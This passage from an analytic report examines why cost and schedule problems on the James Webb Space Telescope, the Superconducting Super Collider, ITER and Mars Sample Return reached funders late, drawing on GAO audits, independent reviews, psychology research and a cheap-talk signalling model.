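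The panel then allowed for the project's record of overruns, including Northrop Grumman's cost performance index of 0.8. The panel put the adjusted total at $6.5 billion to $7.3 billion, but did not show its calculation. A simple version gives results within that range:

- Goddard's estimate had $2.4 billion left to spend through launch and six months of checks in space. Dividing by 0.8 gives $3.0 billion, which raises the total from $6.0 billion to $6.6 billion.
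- The panel's own estimate had $2.5 billion left to spend. Dividing by 0.8 gives about $3.1 billion, which raises the total from $6.2 billion to about $6.8 billion.

This calculation may be too pessimistic. Both estimates already included reserves, and part of that money could pay for overruns.

The Aerospace Corporation provided two further checks, one based on cost growth in 20 earlier science missions and the other on a model that relates a mission's cost to its complexity.

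| Method | Life cycle cost |
|---|---|
| Goddard's estimate | $6.0 billion |
| Panel's adjustment of the project's budget | $6.2 billion |
| Both estimates adjusted for past overruns | $6.5–7.3 billion |
| Cost growth on 20 earlier missions | $6.5–6.8 billion |
| Complexity model | $6–7 billion |
| Panel's judgment | $6.2–6.8 billion |

The panel adopted an estimate of $6.5 billion, the middle of its range and $1.4 billion more than NASA's $5.1 billion. The launch would be delayed 15 months from June 2014.

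The methods agreed fairly well, but they were not independent. The first two relied heavily on the project's own figures, and the index adjustment started from their results. The 20 earlier missions were smaller and cheaper than Webb. The total also did not fully cover rare but serious problems, such as a damaged sunshield or a structural failure during testing. The Aerospace Corporation thought such problems could delay the launch by more than a year, at about $300 million a year. Illingworth later called the estimate "necessarily short and superficial". The panel itself recommended a full estimate of the remaining work and at least two independent estimates.

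The $6.5 billion total also depended on quick funding. The panel's plan required $710 million in fiscal year 2011 and $640 million in 2012, while the President's budget had $445 million and $379 million. Without the extra money, the project would have to postpone more work, which would delay the launch and raise the total again. The project team told the panel that the launch would slip to 2017, 2018 or later if NASA limited the project's annual funding, as the Astrophysics Division proposed.

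### Recommendations and NASA's response

The panel made 22 recommendations. Bolden said he agreed with its findings on the day NASA published the report, and NASA later answered each recommendation in writing. The most important were:

| Recommendation | NASA's response |
|---|---|
| Set a new baseline that includes threats, with 80% confidence and 25% reserves every year | Agreed to 80% confidence and "adequate reserves" each year |
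| Commission a new independent cost estimate and reconcile the plan with it | Agreed "in principle", but preferred a review of the project's own cost and schedule model |
| Move Webb out of the Astrophysics Division | Created a separate program whose director reported to NASA's associate administrator |
| Make Goddard's director responsible for the project, answering to the science directorate | Made the director responsible, but answering to NASA's Administrator |
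| Use one system for threats and liens, and track how likely each threat is | Agreed and began work on it |
| Pay for all postponed work in 2011 | Said this depended on Congress's appropriation |
| Hold executive meetings with Northrop Grumman every month or two | Held the first on December 1–2, 2010, and planned quarterly reviews |

NASA also replaced the project's manager and business manager and assigned cost analysts to work only on Webb. It accepted the Test Assessment Team's proposals to cut testing at Goddard from 14 months to 10 and at Johnson Space Center in Houston from 167 days to 90.

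NASA's answer on the independent estimate was the least convincing. It argued that such estimates give a total but don't show how much money a project needs each year, while a model combining cost, schedule and risk covers both. Lacking yearly amounts would be a serious weakness, given Webb's badly timed reserves, but the 2008 independent estimate did include them, since the panel had been able to compare it with the baseline year by year. Under NASA's approach, the project would build the model and the standing review board would assess it. In 2008 the same board had recommended a budget well below the independent estimate.

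NASA admitted that in 2008 it lacked a "strong, robust independent analysis capability". It promised to change its rules so that the associate administrator could order an estimate directly from the agency's cost evaluation office, though the change would not require him to. In December 2011 Illingworth thought NASA had completed every part of its response except strengthening that office.

The extra money was harder to obtain than the management changes. Clark (2010), in *Hubble successor mired in budgetary black hole*, reported that Associate Administrator Chris Scolese doubted NASA would find $250 million. According to SpaceNews, Bolden told reporters two days later that he saw no reason to change Webb's funding or schedule until he knew whether the new management was working. The panel had warned that better management and extra funding had to go together. Wanting a better plan before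 asking for more money was sensible, but waiting would force the project to postpone more work. Webb received about $515 million for 2011, nearly $200 million less than the panel's plan required.

The late news also disrupted planning for other telescopes. On August 13, ten days before the panel first met, a committee of astronomers published its priorities for the next decade. According to the House science committee's briefing paper, the astronomers had assumed, partly because of NASA's assurances, that Webb would launch by the middle of the decade. Their first choice for a large new mission was a $1.6 billion infrared telescope. Alan Stern, a former head of NASA's science directorate, said that even in the best case Webb's extra cost would "virtually wipe out" the astronomers' plans.

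### What NASA already knew

Much of the panel's evidence was already somewhere inside NASA or at its contractor.

| Evidence | Who had it before the panel met |
|---|---|
| Threats and liens missing from the budget | Northrop Grumman and the project |
| Independent estimate $643 million above the baseline | NASA's cost estimators and the standing review board |
| Repeated postponement of work | The project, the Astrophysics Division and senior agency managers |
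| Reserves concentrated in later years | NASA's senior managers and, by late 2009, Congress |
| Launch in 2017 or later if NASA limited yearly funding | The project |

The panel's main contribution was to combine this evidence into a new total. It also showed that the 2008 budget was essentially the previous budget request, and that NASA's own work had overrun at least as badly as the contractor's. The panel went from its first meeting to its final report in 67 days, so a lack of data had not been the main obstacle. NASA could have ordered the same review after the first few red ratings.

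NASA might have reached a higher estimate in 2010 without the letter. Morse expected the standing review board to finish its assessment in September, and NASA to have a plan by November for its budget talks with the White House. But that plan would probably have stayed confidential until the President's next budget request in early 2011. When NASA revised Webb's budget again after the panel's report, Illingworth struggled for some time to get information because the administration kept the details confidential while preparing the budget. The board might also have concentrated on the remaining work and said less about why headquarters had accepted the 2008 budget.

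NASA was legally required to notify Congress when it expected a major program to exceed its baseline cost by more than 15% or its schedule by more than six months, but this did not produce an earlier warning. Seven red ratings did not trigger the requirement, because NASA's official forecast was still close to $5 billion with a launch in June 2014. NASA notified Congress on October 28, 2010, six days after the panel briefed headquarters. That was 27 months after the Confirmation Review, when NASA already had an independent estimate showing that its budget was too low.

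## Whether later reviews brought bad news sooner, 2011 to 2026

The Webb telescope launched on December 25, 2021, more than six years after the date the 2010 panel had given, and cost nearly 50% more than the panel had estimated. By then NASA had a separate headquarters office for the telescope, and Congress's auditors reported on it every year. These arrangements were tested hardest in 2017 and 2018, when the project fell badly behind schedule for a second time.

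### How far off the 2010 panel was

| Date of estimate | Made by | Life cycle cost | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2010 | Independent panel | $6.5 billion | September 2015 |
| September 2011 | NASA, in a new plan called the replan | $8.835 billion | October 2018 |
| June 2018 | NASA, after a second independent review | $9.66 billion | March 2021 |

In 2020 NASA delayed the launch again, partly because of the pandemic, but did not expect to need more money. The 2018 estimate is therefore a reasonable figure for the final cost. By that measure, the panel's cost estimate was about $3.2 billion too low. Its launch date was 75 months too early.

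Most of the cost error appeared within a year, when the replan added $2.3 billion and 37 months to the panel's figures. The technical mistakes that delayed the telescope in 2018 came years later. Together with everything else that went wrong after 2011, they can explain at most the remaining $0.8 billion and 38 months.

Illingworth (2011), in *Statement of Garth Illingworth at House Hearing on the James Webb Space*, attributed the first increase to late funding. Webb got $530 million in fiscal year 2012, after a shortfall of nearly $200 million the year before. Over the two years, it got roughly $305 million less than the panel had planned, and the panel's forecast had depended on that money.

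But late funding probably accounts for only part of the $2.3 billion increase. If postponed work costs two to three times its original price, postponing $305 million of it adds between $305 million and $610 million. Even if late funding caused the whole 37-month delay, that would account for about $1.3 billion, a little over half of the increase, at the $34.7 million a month the project was spending in 2018.

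Much of the rest probably comes from the panel's estimate. Senator Mikulski had asked for the minimum cost to launch, not the most likely cost, and the panel had warned that it had no time for a deeper independent estimate. NASA then spent much of 2011 estimating the cost task by task and adding reserves to every year. Even the highest figure from any of the panel's methods, $7.3 billion, was $1.5 billion below NASA's result.

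The panel was right to recommend a full estimate, but its own number was too low. NASA's official figure before the panel met was $5.1 billion. The panel's estimate was $1.4 billion higher, which was less than a third of the eventual $4.6 billion increase.

### A headquarters office, a cost cap and yearly audits

NASA's new Webb program office at headquarters reported to both the head of the science directorate and the agency's associate administrator. In November 2011, Congress capped the telescope's development cost at $8 billion and directed GAO to audit the project every year, according to GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2014). With annual audits, Congress no longer depended on a worried senator to request a review.

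The standing review board was also stricter than it had been in 2008. Illingworth reported that the board, now chaired by Jean Oliver, rejected an early version of the replan because its funding rose too steeply between 2012 and 2013. NASA changed the yearly amounts. The Aerospace Corporation, NASA's independent estimators and Goddard separately checked the new plan.

The replan included 13 months of funded schedule reserve, or time set aside for delays, which was more than Goddard's rules required. NASA reported a 66% chance of meeting both the cost and the launch date. The 2010 panel had recommended budgeting at 80% confidence, and Illingworth thought NASA's approach was consistent with that advice. The two percentages may not be comparable, because the chance of meeting both targets is no higher than the chance of meeting either one.

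Illingworth said he had more confidence in this plan than in those of many other missions he had followed, but that nobody could guarantee the cost or the date. He had reason to be confident, because NASA had fixed the faults that he and his colleagues had identified. However, the telescope's next delays came mostly from different kinds of faults.

The late discovery of Webb's problems cost other missions money. *NASA Preliminary Observations on the Management of Space Telescopes* (Chaplain, 2017) reports that NASA had to find another $1.4 billion for Webb between 2012 and 2017. About half came from the science directorate's four divisions, mostly through cuts to future missions, operating missions and research.

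### What the yearly audits found

For five years GAO's auditors watched the project use up its spare time.

| Date | Schedule reserve left |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | 14 months |
| December 2014 | 11 months |
| December 2015 | Almost 9 months |
| December 2016 | 6 months |
| September 2017 | None |

The trend alone would not have predicted the last row. Between December 2014 and December 2016, the project used about two and a half months of reserve a year. At that rate it would still have had more than a month left in October 2018. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2016) accordingly described the telescope as on track for its launch date and budget, but the reserve was gone nine months later.

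But GAO had repeatedly explained why the rate might not hold. Engineers usually find the most problems when they join the parts of a spacecraft and test them together. Webb had five such periods over almost seven years, while the average for Goddard's other projects was just over two years. GAO also pointed out in 2014 that a delay of weeks to any of the telescope's five major parts could postpone the launch.

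One of the 2010 panel's main remedies was to track threats better and include every known one in the budget. This was an improvement on 2008, but in its 2014 audit GAO also found that almost 70% of the reserve money spent since the replan had gone to problems that the project's budget system had not listed as threats. Two-thirds of the risks on Northrop Grumman's list in April 2014 had not been there in September 2011.

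The official schedule still left out some warnings. Northrop Grumman was building a cooler for one of Webb's instruments under a separate subcontract, and its manager for that work thought the delivery schedule adopted in April 2013 was too optimistic. GAO found that the schedule omitted significant risks the company had identified. The cooler's three main components then ran 9 to 14.5 months late. By March 2015 the cooler was expected to cost about three times the original estimate, SpaceNews reported.

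GAO's main recommendation was that NASA recalculate its confidence in the cost and launch date, since the 66% figure dated from 2011. NASA agreed in 2012 but later decided that its monthly analyses were enough. Those relied largely on earned value, which leaves out future risks. GAO eventually closed the recommendation because too little time remained before launch for a new calculation to help. Chaplain, who directed GAO's work on Webb, told a House subcommittee that an updated calculation might have predicted the delays. That is plausible but impossible to check, because the result would have depended on how well the project's managers understood the risks ahead.

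GAO also recommended in 2012 that NASA check the reliability of its contractors' data more formally, and GAO was still asking for this in December 2015.

### The interviews Northrop Grumman refused

In 2014 GAO tried to do part of the missing analysis itself. It planned to estimate how likely Northrop Grumman was to finish the prime contract within its budget. The method required private, anonymous interviews with the engineers and managers who knew the risks.

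Northrop Grumman would allow the analysis only with a manager present at each interview. GAO had gone ahead under a similar restriction at the Super Collider, but this time it abandoned the analysis.

The company's senior vice president, Jeffery Grant, told SpaceNews that the 30 employees were junior or mid-level staff who had no experience with government auditors and would be intimidated. He said he was not worried about their candor. Chaplain replied that intimidation had never been a problem when GAO did this kind of work elsewhere. She told Congress that refusing access could be a sign that an organization "is afraid of what we will find".

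NASA did not support GAO either. According to GAO, NASA and the project argued that no outside organization could fully understand Webb's risks, so an outside estimate would be too pessimistic. Outsiders do have that difficulty, but both earlier independent estimates of Webb's cost, from 2008 and 2010, had been too low.

NASA offered to do its own analysis of the contract and share the results with Congress. Congress therefore got a risk estimate from the agency whose forecasts it was trying to check. A NASA official also told GAO that the project would not use the analysis to manage the work.

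In 2018, when the telescope was already late, the second independent review of Webb held several interviews on the condition that it would not attribute what people said. The reviewers called these conversations "invaluable". NASA, not Congress, had appointed the review board, which may explain why it got the privacy that GAO was refused.

### Who warned first in 2017

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | The project asks for a launch between March and June 2019 instead of October 2018 |
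| Soon afterward | Northrop Grumman tells the project it will probably need up to three more months |
| December 6, 2017 | GAO tells a House subcommittee that more delay is likely |
| February 28, 2018 | GAO repeats the warning in its yearly audit |
| March 27, 2018 | NASA postpones the launch to about May 2020 |
| June 27, 2018 | NASA postpones it to March 30, 2021 |

Northrop Grumman gave the first specific warning that the 2019 dates were in danger. Its technicians had practiced unfolding the sunshield, a structure the size of a tennis court that keeps the telescope cold, and the work had taken longer than planned. The extra time cut the reserve in the new schedule from four months to about one. The exact date is not established, but the warning came after the September request and before GAO's testimony.

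GAO was the first to warn Congress of a delay. Chaplain testified nearly four months before NASA's March announcement and almost seven months before NASA gave the 2021 date. She also warned that the $8 billion cap might not be enough. Her warning would have been more useful if she had estimated the delay's length and cost.

Tom Young, a former director of Goddard and a retired aerospace executive, told the December hearing that he was not concerned about a delay of roughly six months, according to The Space Review. He was referring to the delay NASA had already announced, but his remark may have made GAO's warning of another one seem less urgent. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2018) put the remaining reserve at only 1.5 months. When NASA announced the next postponement a month later, SpacePolicyOnline's *JWST Slips Another Year to 2020, Could Breach $8 Billion Cost Cap* called it "not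 a surprise".

The May 2020 date came from a review led by Paul McConnaughey of NASA, according to Scientific American's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope Slips to 2020, and Astronomy Suffers*. NASA then asked Young to chair a larger independent board. After two months, the board found the schedule still too optimistic, The Space Review reported.

### What Young's board found

NASA (2018) published the board's report with its own reply. The board described several small mistakes with large consequences. Technicians cleaned valves in the propulsion system with a solvent that damaged them, because nobody had asked the manufacturer whether it was safe. A wiring error applied too much voltage to pressure sensors, and the inspector who should have caught it took the technician's word that the wiring was right. In spring 2018, fasteners came loose from the sunshield's cover during a test with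 intense sound.

Young named five causes of the 29-month delay from October 2018, according to Spaceflight Now's *Webb’s launch delayed to 2021 at an extra cost*: human errors, hidden faults, inexperience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism and the complexity of the system. Only some of those were foreseeable in 2017. At 70% confidence, the board's schedule model gave a launch date of August 2020 without the loose fasteners and March 2021 with them. About 22 months of the delay therefore had other causes, and about seven months came from the fasteners, a fault that nobody knew about until the test.

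The project had evidence of the larger part well before 2018. Northrop Grumman was already working more slowly than planned between July and September 2017. From July to the following March, the project completed only about half the tasks it had scheduled. The remaining schedule left little room to catch up, since 70% of the work was already planned on a six- or seven-day week. The board concluded that the project had not fully understood its risks or how they could affect the launch.

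The board calculated the cost of the delay by multiplying the project's recent spending by the length of the delay:

$34.7 million a month × 29 months ≈ $1 billion.

NASA's own estimate of Webb's life cycle cost rose by slightly less, about $0.8 billion. Both figures consist largely of the cost of employing engineers and technicians for longer, so for a project at this stage, a late warning about the schedule is also a late warning about the cost.

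The board traced reports on their way up and found only minor differences in wording between the monthly reports at Goddard and those in the science directorate. The larger discrepancies were in the summaries for the directorate's quarterly reviews and for more senior officials, which readers could take as "de-emphasizing the severity" of the problems. In 2009 senior officials had misunderstood the red ratings they received, whereas in 2017 officials at the same level were getting a milder account.

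Some Webb reports also used a yellow rating for a "minor issue". Under NASA's usual practice, yellow means that a problem may compromise the project but its manager has the means to deal with it. Members of the science working group, the astronomers who advised the project, told the board that the delays had taken them completely by surprise.

Part of the confusion came from the 2011 reforms. Some people told the board that the program director at headquarters reported to NASA's associate administrator, and others said the director reported to the head of the science directorate. They also disagreed about whether Goddard's director was responsible for the telescope's success or only for supplying staff and buildings. The board recommended a single reporting line from the project manager through Goddard's director to the head of the science directorate.

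NASA accepted the intent of every recommendation and promised to use the same charts at every level. It said ratings might still differ for good reason, for example when headquarters held reserve money that the project manager could not spend. It said it would explain such differences openly. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019) reports that NASA also placed more of its own staff at Northrop Grumman's plant and audited the company's designs.

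Young told reporters that NASA had a "very high probability" of keeping the March 2021 date if it followed the board's advice rigorously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If NASA can overcome human error and other problems, its James Webb* (2018). NASA brought his board back that fall to check whether it had followed the advice, and the board reported its findings in February 2019 (NASA, *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Review Board Assessment Report*, 2019). A month later, SpaceNews reported that Young was worried the work was again taking longer than expected. This time NASA agreed to recalculate its confidence in the cost and schedule, more than six years after GAO first asked. The telescope launched nine months after the date Young's board had supported. That error was much smaller than the 2010 panel's, though Young's board made its forecast when the project was much closer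 to completion.

### ITER and Mars Sample Return

The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, in southern France. Their founding agreement requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years, whether or not the project is in trouble.

William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the 2013 assessment. His team found serious weaknesses in how the organization ran the project and recommended replacing its director-general sooner than planned. The ITER Council, which represents the member governments, received the findings in late 2013. The public learned of them in February 2014, when *The New Yorker* published the executive summary.

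The governments thus heard about the management problems directly, but they waited much longer for a realistic schedule. In 2013 the official date for ITER's first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, was still 2020. In 2016 the members changed it to 2025. That schedule failed too, despite regular management assessments. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed beginning research in 2034 and starting operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for a working fusion reactor, in 2039 instead of 2035. They estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

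Mars Sample Return was a plan by NASA and the European Space Agency to bring rock samples collected by the Perseverance rover back to Earth. In September 2023 an independent board estimated that the mission would cost $8 billion to $11 billion over its life cycle and had a near-zero chance of launching in 2027 and 2028 as planned. A survey of planetary scientists had used a cost of $5.3 billion the year before. The independent board's chairman, Orlando Figueroa, had served on Young's board.

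NASA published the board's report the same month. In April 2024 the agency said that $11 billion was too expensive and that waiting until 2040 for the samples was unacceptable, and it asked for cheaper designs. In 2025 the White House proposed ending the program, and in January 2026 Congress declined to fund it in its existing form.

The board reviewed Mars Sample Return before NASA had held its Confirmation Review, when most of the money was still unspent. NASA had already spent about $3 billion on Webb by the time the 2010 panel gave Congress a realistic total cost, which made cancellation much less attractive. Because the bad news about the Mars project came earlier, Congress could end it at a lower cost, and did so.

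### The lags compared

| Case | First internal warning | Funder told | Lag | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider, total cost | Early summer 1990 | Figure known by May 1991; GAO's own total in May 1993 | About 10 months for the figure, 35 for GAO's total | House hearing, then GAO's audit |
| Webb, 2008 budget | July 2008 at the latest | October 2010 | At least 27 months | Senator's request for a review |
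| Webb, delay beyond 2019 | Fall 2017; exact date not established | General warning in December 2017; date and cost in June 2018 | Under 3 months for the warning, about 7 to 9 for the date and cost | GAO's yearly audit work, then Young's board |
| ITER, management problems | Not established | Late 2013 | Cannot be calculated | Assessment required every two years |
| Mars Sample Return, cost and launch dates | Not established | September 2023 | Cannot be calculated | Independent review commissioned by NASA |

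Webb's lag in reporting bad news fell from at least 27 months to at most nine, and Congress had a general warning within three. Yearly audits partly explain the improvement, because GAO was already studying the project when Northrop Grumman's warning arrived. But the two lags are not fully comparable, because in 2008 NASA had an independent estimate of the total cost and set it aside. In the fall of 2017, nobody is known to have had a figure near the final cost, and the loose fasteners would not be discovered for months.

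## Why bad news travels slowly: the explanations tested

There are at least four possible reasons why trouble at the Super Collider and Webb was discovered late. Managers may honestly believe a low estimate, or they may know it is too low and use it to win approval. Employees may hold back bad news because they fear the reaction. Or the news may reach officials who cannot or will not analyze it. Each cause calls for a different remedy. An outside estimate can correct an honest mistake, but it does little good if officials ignore it.

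### Honest optimism

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) argues that plans normally resemble best-case scenarios. Participants described how a task might go badly, but they tended to disregard that scenario when predicting how long the task would take.

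Webb's managers did something similar on a much larger scale. They kept lists of threats, in effect a written pessimistic scenario, but left those threats out of the 2008 budget. If the experiment is a guide, asking a team to list what could go wrong will not make its forecast realistic unless someone also includes those problems in it.

NASA's Office of Inspector General thought optimism affected the whole agency. For *NASA's Challenges to Meeting Cost, Schedule, and Performance Goals* (2012), its auditors interviewed 85 people, including current and former administrators, center directors and project managers. Every project manager they asked described his or her project as successful, regardless of what had happened to its cost and schedule. The auditors also read the plans for seven projects, which all defined technical success clearly but had no measure of success for cost or schedule.

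The auditors' best example is the Mars Science Laboratory, which carried the Curiosity rover. Its senior managers had worked on an earlier pair of successful Mars rovers. Program officials said this success led the managers to accept the project team's optimistic estimates and give less weight to independent assessments suggesting that the mission needed more money and time. The mission missed its 2009 launch window and had to wait two years for the next one. Its life cycle cost rose from $1.6 billion to about $2.5 billion.

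These interviews are better evidence of what NASA's employees believed than of what caused the overruns. Optimism is a flattering explanation for them to give, because they considered it essential to building spacecraft that nobody had built before. Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees also named unstable funding as one of the most significant challenges. Honest forecasters should eventually learn from their mistakes, and if NASA's errors were honest, it was slow to correct for them. The auditors cite a Congressional Budget Office study of 72 NASA projects between 1977 and 2000, whose combined budgets grew by 61%, from $41.1 billion to $66.3 billion.

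The Super Collider's 1990 estimate, which assumed rapid hiring and prompt funding, also resembled a best case. But an optimist and someone who deliberately understates the cost can produce the same budget. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know whether the people responsible privately expected a higher figure.

### Deliberate understatement

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) makes the best-known argument that planners lie about costs. It compares estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion, in 20 countries on five continents. Excluding inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more.

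Flyvbjerg and colleagues found a strong bias toward low estimates across 258 projects. Random mistakes would have made some estimates too high and others too low, largely cancelling out. The researchers concluded that error could not explain the bias and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation", by which they meant lying to get projects approved.

The statistics are stronger evidence that estimates are biased than that anyone meant to mislead. Optimism can also make estimates too low. So can funding the cheapest proposals, even if every estimator is honest and the estimates for all proposals are right on average. Suppose two proposed projects would each cost $1 billion, and honest estimators, working independently, are equally likely to put each one at $0.8 billion or $1.2 billion. A government that funds the cheaper proposal will choose one priced at $0.8 billion three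 times out of four, and that project will run 25% over its estimate.

Changes in scope are another difficulty. If a government approves one design and builds a larger one, the original estimate may have been reasonable for the design it approved. This also applies to the Super Collider, which was redesigned in 1990.

Selection may describe the collider and Webb better than lying does. In both cases officials had more than one estimate and chose a figure well below the highest, and all the estimators could have been honest. The question is then why the officials chose the figures they did, and there is little evidence about their motives. The 2010 panel, for example, did not report why the chair of Webb's review board preferred a lower budget.

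The closest thing to a private estimate at the collider is a warning about foreign money. Department officials gave it to the White House a few months before the department counted on $1.7 billion from abroad. They may have expected the money to arrive late rather than not at all, so the warning does not prove that they knew the baseline was false.

The department also chose to leave out $1.2 billion in known costs, but its policy had once allowed this, so the omission does not prove an intent to mislead either.

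According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, NASA employees described an incentive to understate costs, which they called the "Hubble Psychology". They expected that a project that overspent would get more money, and that its later scientific success would make people forget the overrun. In 1977 NASA estimated that Hubble would cost $200 million. It cost about $1.2 billion, but people now generally regard it as a national treasure. A manager who expects the same treatment has little to lose from a low estimate. Congress eventually provided the extra money for Webb, though it refused to do so for the collider.

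### Reluctance to report bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published experiments on what they called the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they tried to isolate the effect of the news itself from other influences, such as the recipient's earlier behavior toward the messenger or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

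Vaswani (2014) summarizes an experiment in which participants had a message for someone called Glen. Their willingness to deliver it depended on how pleasant they thought he would find the news. After Glen prompted them, all but one passed it on. This suggests that a direct question can overcome some of the reluctance, at least when the messenger has little to lose.

Later experiments found the effect in other settings. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. People who found the cards returned more with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people were more reluctant to deliver bad news than good, whether the recipient contacted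 them face to face, by text message or by email. The results suggested that this reluctance came more from a private fear of distressing the recipient than from concern about making a bad impression.

A project manager has stronger reasons to keep quiet than someone who finds a postcard. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* summarizes research on software projects by Mark Keil and others. In a 2007 study, Snow, Keil and Wallace reviewed the records of 56 experienced project managers. The managers' reports were biased 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

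In other studies, employees were less likely to report a problem if they thought they were responsible for it or that there was still time to fix it. Managers were more likely to slant their reports if the executive above them had power over their careers. *Biased project status reports*, based on a survey of 91 information systems professionals working on government projects, found more biased reports on large and important projects and on those with weak controls.

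The Super Collider was large, important and weakly controlled. The software research also suggests that the project director's direct line to the Secretary of Energy could have made his reports less candid. But the research is only a rough guide, because much of it relies on people's accounts of their own behavior, and software teams differ from accelerator laboratories.

Some of the collider's records fit this explanation, including the construction subcontractor's altered reports, but the auditors' summary gave no motive for the alterations. Fear of upsetting people cannot explain why the laboratory's division managers also hesitated to report savings. They were protecting their budgets, and that motive could also explain some of the silence about overruns.

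Reluctance to report bad news is a poor explanation for what happened on Webb between 2008 and 2010, because the project repeatedly rated its own cost red and Northrop Grumman presented the threats it had identified every month. Reluctance may help explain which problems people reported most readily. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a study in which Americans were more willing to report a problem when they could blame an outside vendor. That would fit the complaints about Northrop Grumman that reached NASA headquarters. But NASA also measured the contractor's performance more closely than its own, which would have brought more of the contractor's problems to headquarters even if no one was shifting blame.

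Reluctance to pass on bad news fits the events of 2017 better. That year, summaries for senior officials described Webb's delays more mildly than lower-level reports did. But shortening a report removes detail, and the board that compared the documents did not establish that anyone had softened the summaries on purpose.

### A mathematical model of biased reports

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what a decision maker can learn from an adviser who knows more but wants a somewhat different decision. Crawford and Sobel found that the adviser reports only a range containing the true value, even if he knows the value exactly.

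A simple version shows why. A project's condition is a number from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (perfect), with every value equally likely. Only the manager knows the number. Headquarters wants to treat the project according to its true condition, but the manager wants it treated as if it were 0.1 better, perhaps to avoid outside interference. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the treatment it wants and the treatment the project gets.

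Exact reports would not be credible. If headquarters believed them, the manager of a project at 0.5 would report 0.6. Headquarters would learn to subtract 0.1, and the manager would then exaggerate more.

A report with two categories, "poor" and "good", can be credible. Call the dividing point *t*. After a report of "poor", headquarters knows only that the condition is between 0 and *t*, so it acts on the average, *t*/2. After "good", it acts on the average of the upper range, (1 + *t*)/2. A manager whose project is exactly at *t* must have no preference between the two reports. The treatment he wants, *t* + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the two treatments on offer:

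*t* + 0.1 = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 0.25

This gives *t* = 0.3. Headquarters treats a "poor" project as 0.15 and a "good" one as 0.65. A manager whose project is at 0.2 wants it treated as 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he admits that it is poor. If he called it good, headquarters would give it much less help than even he thinks it needs. A manager at 0.4 wants 0.5, which is closer to 0.65, so he reports "good".

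With a bias of *b*, the dividing point is 0.5 − 2*b*. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, and reports contain no information. The next table lists the most informative reports possible at several levels of bias. The last column shows how much they reduce headquarters' uncertainty, measured as variance.

| Manager's bias | Credible categories | Dividing points | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
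| 0 | Exact report | None needed | 100% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

A project can report in three credible categories only if its bias is below 1/12, or about 0.083. With a bias of 0.1, it can still put red, yellow and green on its charts, but the colors can carry only two distinct meanings, so yellow and green, for instance, might mean the same thing.

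The ranges are also unequal. With two categories and a bias of 0.1, red covers the worst 30% of conditions and green the other 70%. A green rating could describe a nearly perfect project or one at 0.31, which is almost bad enough to be red. Headquarters should therefore question green ratings more than red ones. Red ratings, including Webb's, are also imprecise, because a project at 0.01 gets the same color as one at 0.29.

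The model leaves out several things that mattered in the real projects. In the model, the manager knows the project's condition, but the collider's managers had no working cost system for most of the project. Headquarters in the model knows the manager's bias and interprets every report correctly, but Webb's senior officials misread the red ratings because they trusted the baseline behind them. The real reports also passed through several offices, each with its own interests.

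In the model, lying carries no penalty. Auditors, contracts and reputations can create one, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies that case. It also describes a rival approach in which the receiver can verify information, so the sender can withhold facts but cannot lie. Silence is then suspicious, because a manager with good news would want to prove it. Chaplain of GAO reasoned this way about Northrop Grumman's refusal to allow private interviews.

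Giving headquarters its own source of information might make a project's reports less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, added such a source to Sobel and Crawford's model and found that this effect was possible. Headquarters could therefore gain less than expected from an independent estimate. This is a theoretical possibility, and nothing in the records of the two projects shows that it happened.

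### Officials who receive the news and do not use it

The model always has an outcome in which reports convey nothing, whatever the manager's bias. If headquarters ignores every report, the manager has no reason to make them informative, and headquarters then loses nothing by ignoring them. An agency that collects reports without analyzing them may therefore encourage poor reporting.

Officials often had bad news about both projects and did not use it. The Energy Department neglected the collider subcontractors' cost reports, and NASA had no analysts to test the reports on Webb. These failures are the best-documented causes of the late discovery of trouble in either project, partly because an auditor can check whether an office had analysts without guessing what anyone was thinking.

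It is harder to establish that officials *chose* not to look. NASA's Astrophysics Division had other missions to protect and the Energy Department had a collider to defend, so both had a reason to prefer the lower estimate. That reason may not have been decisive, since officials could also have believed the independent estimators were wrong.

MIT Sloan Management Review reports similar behavior elsewhere. Many auditors told researchers that executives played down or ignored their warnings about troubled projects. In an experiment, 60 students judged a negative report partly by the credibility of the person who delivered it. A follow-up found that executives are more likely to ignore people with no official role in reporting problems.

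The article also discusses HealthCare.gov, the US government's $630 million health insurance website. A consulting firm warned of many of the site's problems in late March 2013, and some high-ranking White House officials reportedly heard about the findings in April. Some lawmakers said that Congress was still hearing in September that the project was on track. The site failed when it launched on October 1.

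### Independent review at the National Ignition Facility

Independent review is a popular remedy because it might help with all four problems. Outsiders should be less optimistic, have less reason to understate costs or protect colleagues, and have time to analyze reports. But the National Ignition Facility had several reviews, and none gave the Energy Department an early warning.

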